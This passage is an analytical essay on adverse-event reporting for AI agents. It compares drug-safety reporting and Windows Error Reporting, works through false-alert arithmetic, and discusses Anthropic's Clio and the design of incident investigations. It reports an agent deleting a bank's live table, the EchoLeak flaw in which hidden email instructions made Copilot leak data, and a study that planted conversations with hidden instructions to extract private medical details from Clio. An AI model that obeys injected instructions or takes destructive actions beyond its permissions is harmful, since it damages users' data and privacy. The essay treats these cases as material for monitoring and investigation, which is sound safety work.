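Several proposals would extend this kind of reporting to AI in general. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts at the governor's request, calls an adverse event reporting system a critical first step towards using data to judge the costs and benefits of regulation, and draws partly on medical systems as models. It notes that some systems encourage reports by accepting them anonymously or in confidence. Proposals differ more on what people should report. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) contrasts the EU's reporting duty, which covers only serious incidents, with proposals to include every incident and near miss. It warns that a wider duty means more work for those who file reports and those who must read them. Drug safety rules compromise by letting people report anything they suspect, while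 setting short deadlines only for companies and only for the more serious cases.

The word "incident" has no fixed meaning. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compares the definitions that three public trackers use. The OECD's requires actual harm or a breach of rights. The AI Incident Database's includes alleged harm and near harm. AIAAIC's covers only events that have become public. The bank's deleted table, which staff quietly restored that evening, would qualify under the AI Incident Database's definition and arguably under the OECD's, but not under AIAAIC's. A PRR calculated from reports that mix these definitions would mean very little.

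Medicine avoids much of this confusion by using shared dictionaries. Reports from Japan and Spain can use the same code for a drug and the same term for a reaction. The dose is a number, and one tablet is chemically the same as the next. "Claude" or "GPT" is a much vaguer description, because what an agent does depends on the model version, the customer's instructions, and the agent's tools and permissions, any of which may change from week to week. Two reports of "deleted data" involving the same model may have different causes, and a deletion and an unwanted email may come from the same fault.

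A doctor also examines the patient, and is trained and professionally obliged to do so. Many AI customers have nobody in that position. A customer that doesn't know which model its software contains couldn't provide the equivalent of the suspected drug's name, one of the four facts a drug report needs to be valid.

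## How much a developer must see to find the fault

Drug regulators can accept a report with only four facts because they can ask the doctor for more. An AI developer that receives an alert, or a short report without the conversation, may have no right to see more. Yet it has to confirm that the model misbehaved, find out why and correct the fault, and each of these tasks usually requires more information than the one before.

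### Why most alerts would be false

Suppose, with invented numbers, that customers run 10 million sessions a day on a developer's models and that 100 of them are harmful. A detector catches 95% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It then raises 95 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones:

95 / (95 + 10,000) = 0.9%

Harmful sessions are so rare that fewer than one alert in 100 is real, even though the detector correctly clears 99.9% of harmless sessions. If 10,000 sessions a day were harmful, the same detector would raise 9,500 true alerts, and nearly half of all its alerts would be real. To match that proportion with only 100 harmful sessions a day, it could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless session in 100,000.

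Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave error rates when it announced its new monitoring system. These rates matter because OpenAI may act against an account based on an alert.

Repeated alerts can make that decision safer. An account with 1,000 harmless sessions a day would raise about one false alert a day on average. Ten in a day would be suspicious if false alerts occurred at random, but they cluster around certain kinds of work. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic's safety classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. A security-testing company might set off dozens of alerts every day. Repeated alerts also help mainly with misuse, such as attempted theft, where the person keeps trying. An agent that deletes the wrong table once raises at most one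 alert.

A developer could also ignore individual alerts and watch the daily total, but a small change would be hard to see. If harmful sessions doubled to 200 a day, the detector would raise 95 more alerts, while chance alone typically moves a daily count of 10,000 by about 100. Over a month the extra alerts would total nearly 3,000 and would stand out from chance, but a new group of customers whose harmless work resembled an attack could cause a similar rise.

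### A second look, and who may take it

The usual remedy is a second stage of review. Suppose a person or a more capable model reads each flagged session, confirming 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirming 1% of the false ones. A second reviewer with the same error rates then checks what is left.

| Stage | Real cases | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100 | – | 0.001% |
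| After the detector | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After one review | 86 | 100 | 46% |
| After two reviews | 77 | 1 | 99% |

The reviews discard 18 real cases but make the cases that remain believable. The calculation assumes the reviewers make mistakes independently. If the detector mistakes a security test for an attack, both reviewers may too, and more false alarms would get through.

The first review also takes the most work. At five minutes per alert, it would need about 105 people working eight hours a day, so in practice software would have to do most of it, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's new systems allow.

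Anthropic leaves any human review to the customer. If 5,000 customers shared the 10,095 alerts equally, each would receive about two a day and see a real one about every 53 days, after roughly 105 false alarms. An employee who sees that many false alarms will probably start closing alerts without reading them. If half the customers never open theirs, the first review confirms 43 real cases instead of 86.

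The developer may not learn the results of the reviews that do take place. In that case, it would still have 10,095 signals and no way of telling which 95 were real, so it couldn't measure its detector's error rate or improve the detector. Customers could solve much of this, without revealing anything about the conversation, by returning one word for each alert: real, false or unsure.

### Windows Error Reporting

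Microsoft faced a similar problem in the late 1990s, when tens of millions of computers ran Windows and Office and its programmers could no longer read crash reports one by one. In 1999 it responded with Windows Error Reporting, which covered about a billion computers ten years later. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009) describes how the system works.

When a program crashes, the computer builds a short label from the program's name and version, the component that failed and the position in the code where it stopped. Crashes with the same label probably have the same cause, so Microsoft groups them into what it calls a *bucket*. If the user agrees, the computer sends the label to Microsoft. In over 90% of cases it sends nothing else, because Microsoft already has enough data about that bucket and only needs to count the new crash.

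If Microsoft needs more, its server requests a *minidump*, a small extract of the computer's memory that shows what the program was doing. Programmers who still cannot find the cause can request the whole memory, log files or settings from the next computers that report the same crash. By default the system tries to collect three memory dumps per bucket every 30 days, but some faults need far more. One team collected 100,000 to investigate a single bucket.

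Windows XP normally saved only a minidump, a small extract of the full crash record. Microsoft could set a computer to save more next time, but the same crash might never happen there again, a weakness that matters for AI. Windows Vista instead saved the complete record of a system crash on the user's machine. It sent Microsoft the extract, and the rest only if Microsoft requested it.

Users had to opt in. A company could also direct its employees' reports to its own server and pass on all, some or none of them. In return, the system told users about known remedies, and 47% of system crash reports led to a software update.

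While testing Vista, programmers fixed 5,000 faults that the system had found, after other tools had found more than 100,000. One maker of low-level Windows software began using the reports in May 2007, and within five months its share of system crashes fell from 7.6% to 3.8%. Glerum and colleagues estimate that Vista computers sent 70 to 80% of their error reports, compared with 40 to 50% for XP, partly because Vista let users agree once to all future reports. By contrast, doctors, who have to fill in a form, report about 6% of adverse drug reactions.

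Faults reported by Windows Error Reporting were 4.5 to 5.1 times more likely to be fixed than faults reported by people. The later journal version of *Debugging in the (Very) Large* attributes the difference to automatic reports recording a program's internal state, whereas people describe symptoms. People may also report more things that programmers see no need to fix, which would explain part of the gap.

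Counting reports was sometimes enough to find a cause that no single report showed. Microsoft once received many crash reports that seemed to point to its own code. It noticed that 96% of the affected computers ran a particular device driver from another company, though a far smaller share of all computers did. That company then found the fault in its driver. An AI developer could count short reports on agents in the same way. If nine of ten agents that deleted live data used the same database connector, and few other agents did, the developer would know where to look without reading any prompts.

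Grouping works less well for rare faults. In four Office programs, the least common faults made up a quarter of the reports but were spread over 88 to 93% of the buckets. The system may also have put 18 to 37% of those programs' reports in the wrong bucket.

The larger difficulty in copying Microsoft's system for AI is detecting the fault. Windows can detect that a program has crashed, but when an agent deletes something it shouldn't, the software around it records only that the deletion succeeded. A model also has no equivalent of the position in the code, which was by far the most useful part of Microsoft's label. A developer could build a label from the model version, the task, the tool, the action and whether the user had asked for that action, but it would separate causes less reliably.

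### Counting faults without identifying customers

Some companies would refuse to send even a label showing that their agent had done damage. Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for embarrassing survey questions, lets a developer estimate how common a fault is without knowing which customers had it.

In one version, the developer asks each customer whether an agent deleted live data last month. The customer secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the customer flips again and answers yes for heads or no for tails, whatever the truth. Software can automate the flips. A yes is weak evidence against any one customer, because a quarter of those with nothing to report also say yes.

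If π is the true share of customers with the fault, p the chance of a truthful answer and λ the share who say yes, then

λ = p × π + (1 − p) / 2

and therefore

π = (λ − (1 − p) / 2) / p

If 2,000 of 10,000 customers had a deletion, on average 1,000 would say yes truthfully and 2,500 would say yes because of the coin. The developer would see 3,500 yeses, so λ, the share of yeses, would be 0.35. The estimate of π, the share of customers who had a deletion, would be (0.35 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.20, which matches the true share. Chance would typically move that estimate by about one percentage point.

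Suppose only ten customers had a deletion. The developer should expect 2,505 yes answers instead of 2,500, but the coin flips alone typically shift the total by about 43, so the developer couldn't notice the ten deletions. It would need answers from roughly three million customers to detect a fault that affects one in 1,000. Even with a good estimate, the developer doesn't know which customers to ask for details.

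### Clio and its successor

Clio, the Anthropic system that Tamkin and colleagues described in December 2024, protects individuals by showing analysts descriptions of groups of similar conversations instead of the conversations themselves. Claude reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details. Clio converts the answers into numerical representations and groups similar ones, and Claude writes a title and short description for each group. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and a final check removes descriptions that contain private information.

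In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio recovered the true mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. It has also found misuse that no single conversation revealed. In one case, many accounts were asking for search keywords on the same topic, and Anthropic traced them to a spam operation.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is "not useful for identifying rare" patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) gives 50 conversations as an example of Clio's minimum group size. If agents at ten companies each broke into a database once, Clio would discard that group or merge it with another. For safety investigations, Anthropic removes the minimum and can trace results to accounts, but Clio then no longer hides individuals from the few staff allowed to use it. These investigations cover some API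 traffic but exclude certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations with zero data retention.

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and opened it to outsiders. Anthropic (2026) reports that teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR each used it to study about 250,000 conversations, none of them from business or API customers. The trial showed that if a researcher words a question badly, Claude may sort conversations into misleading categories. The mistake is hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use such summaries to find misbehaviour.

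Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the descriptions sometimes "assume the worst". When asked what Claude did wrong in a conversation, Claude will always find something unless it can answer "nothing notable". Anthropic had tested the tool's accuracy on topics, but not on judgements of how a model behaved. It advises against using the groups to measure how common a harm is. Two runs on the same data can produce different groups.

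The privacy protection may also be weaker than it looks. Annamalai and colleagues attacked a copy of Clio using invented medical conversations. They knew only the target's age, sex and one symptom. They planted enough similar conversations to form a group with the target's, and hid instructions in them to include the target's details in the group's description. They recovered the medical history in up to 65% of cases and were almost never wrong when they claimed to have found it. Anthropic considers the attack impractical, because outsiders don't know which period a study will sample and most planted conversations would not be picked. It also reports that privacy specialists at Imperial College London could not identify any user from the published data. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people those researchers know, could learn a study's design in advance.

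Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially, which will hide more of the rare faults. Randomised response also hides rare faults, because any method that let a developer notice one accident at one bank would disclose something about that bank.

### What an investigator needs

Once a developer has confirmed that something went wrong, it needs to find the cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sorts possible causes into features of the system (such as training or standing instructions), the circumstances (the task, the tools and the information the agent received), and errors in how the agent noticed, understood, decided or acted.

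The paper's example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant leak confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but the public notices don't explain why the assistant obeyed. It may have mistaken the attacker's instructions for its user's, or it may have recognised that they came from someone else and followed them anyway. These two faults would need different repairs, and to tell which one occurred, a developer needs the email, the intermediate steps and the model's written reasoning. That reasoning is useful evidence, but it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its decision.

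For the bank whose agent deleted a table of payment data, an investigator would want the following:

| Fact | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | Whether other versions do the same |
| Standing instructions | Whether the bank told the agent to finish jobs without asking |
| Tools and permissions | Why a password for test data also opened the live database |
| Every step, including what the tools sent back | Whether anything showed that the database was live |
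| Version of the software around the model | Whether that software lost or altered a warning |
| State of the database before and after | Whether the command ran and what it destroyed |

Faults in the software around a model are easy to overlook. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes how users of Anthropic's coding agent reported very different symptoms in the spring. Three unrelated changes to the product, each affecting different users at different times, had caused the problems, and the model itself had not changed. One fault kept removing Claude's earlier reasoning from later requests, so Claude had less and less record of why it had chosen a course of action. Anthropic had trouble reproducing this at first, partly because an unrelated change in how the product displayed reasoning hid the fault in most sessions. A developer told only that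 the agent had become forgetful would probably suspect the model, but one who could read the requests would see that the reasoning was missing.

An investigator also has to run the model many times, because it may not repeat its mistake. If a fault occurs with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

In the earlier example, a model wrongly deletes live data once in 100,000 tasks. Starting from ordinary tasks, an investigator would need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen. But the fault may be much more common in the situation that led to the accident. If the model deletes the table once in 20 runs when it starts from the bank's exact instructions and the database's exact replies, the investigator would need only 59 runs for the same chance.

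The investigator can then change one thing at a time. If the agent deletes the table in 10 of 200 runs, but in none of 200 after the investigator adds the word "production" to the database's reply, the missing word is probably part of the cause. The investigator can later repeat the same runs to check whether a repair worked. A full record is valuable mainly as a starting point for these experiments.

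Developers can sometimes prevent an incident from recurring without knowing why it happened. A short report would have been enough to suggest Replit's remedy, which was to separate test databases from live ones. Retraining a model is much less certain to work when the developer doesn't know what triggers the fault.

### Asking for more only when needed

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends including redacted logs in an incident report and keeping fuller ones for investigators who ask. It suggests storing complete logs for an initial period, extending that period if an investigation begins, and keeping them longer where an agent handles something risky, such as a user's money. It says a thorough investigation may be impossible under zero data retention. One may still be possible if the customer keeps the log, just as Windows Vista stored the complete record of a crash on the user's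 machine.

Combining this advice with Microsoft's method gives a request in four levels:

| Level | What the customer sends | What the developer can do with it | When to ask for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Category, severity, model version and time | Count alerts and notice large changes | The harm is severe, or several customers send similar signals |
| Structured summary | The task, tool, action, permissions and effect in fixed fields, and whether staff confirmed the fault | Discard false alarms, group similar cases and look for shared tools or versions | A group keeps growing, or its cause is unclear |
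| Redacted record | Every step, with names, figures and secrets replaced | See where the agent went wrong and try to reproduce it | The fault does not reappear |
| Full record, by consent | The whole session, for this investigation only | Repeat the session as closely as possible | – |

The bank would probably start at the second level, since the deletion may not have raised an alert. If its summary matched 11 others in which an agent deleted a live table when asked to clear test data, the developer wouldn't need all 12 conversations. Following Microsoft's default, it could ask the three customers with the least sensitive data for redacted records.

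Redaction can remove evidence of what caused a fault along with the confidential details. For example, an agent might ignore the word "live" in the name of a bank's database, "payments-live". If the bank replaced the name with "database A", the developer would lose the one clue the agent had ignored. Replacing it with "customer-records-live" would hide what the database held but keep the warning. Someone who understands the incident has to choose the replacements, because an automatic tool that blanks out every name would often make the record useless.

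If the fault still doesn't reappear and the bank refuses to release the full record, the bank can run the experiments itself. The developer would send a list of changes to try, and the bank would replay the session on a copy of its system with no access to live data. The bank would then return only the number of deletions under each condition. This takes more skill than filling in a form, so it suits a large bank better than a company of twenty people.

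Going up one level at a time is also slow, and a log kept for 30 days could expire while the two companies discuss the second level. Both companies should therefore preserve whatever they hold once a report is made, as the sample contract clause requires. When someone has been injured, or an agent is still causing damage, the developer should ask for the redacted or full record straight away.

AI developers may not get as high a rate of participation as Microsoft did. Microsoft's users were mostly agreeing to send a label that contained none of their data, and a law firm will hesitate much longer before sending a client's file. If the firms with the most sensitive work always send only the summary, the developer's detailed evidence will come from other kinds of customer, and it could miss faults that arise only in legal or medical work. A customer that kept no record can't send more than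 the summary even if it wants to.
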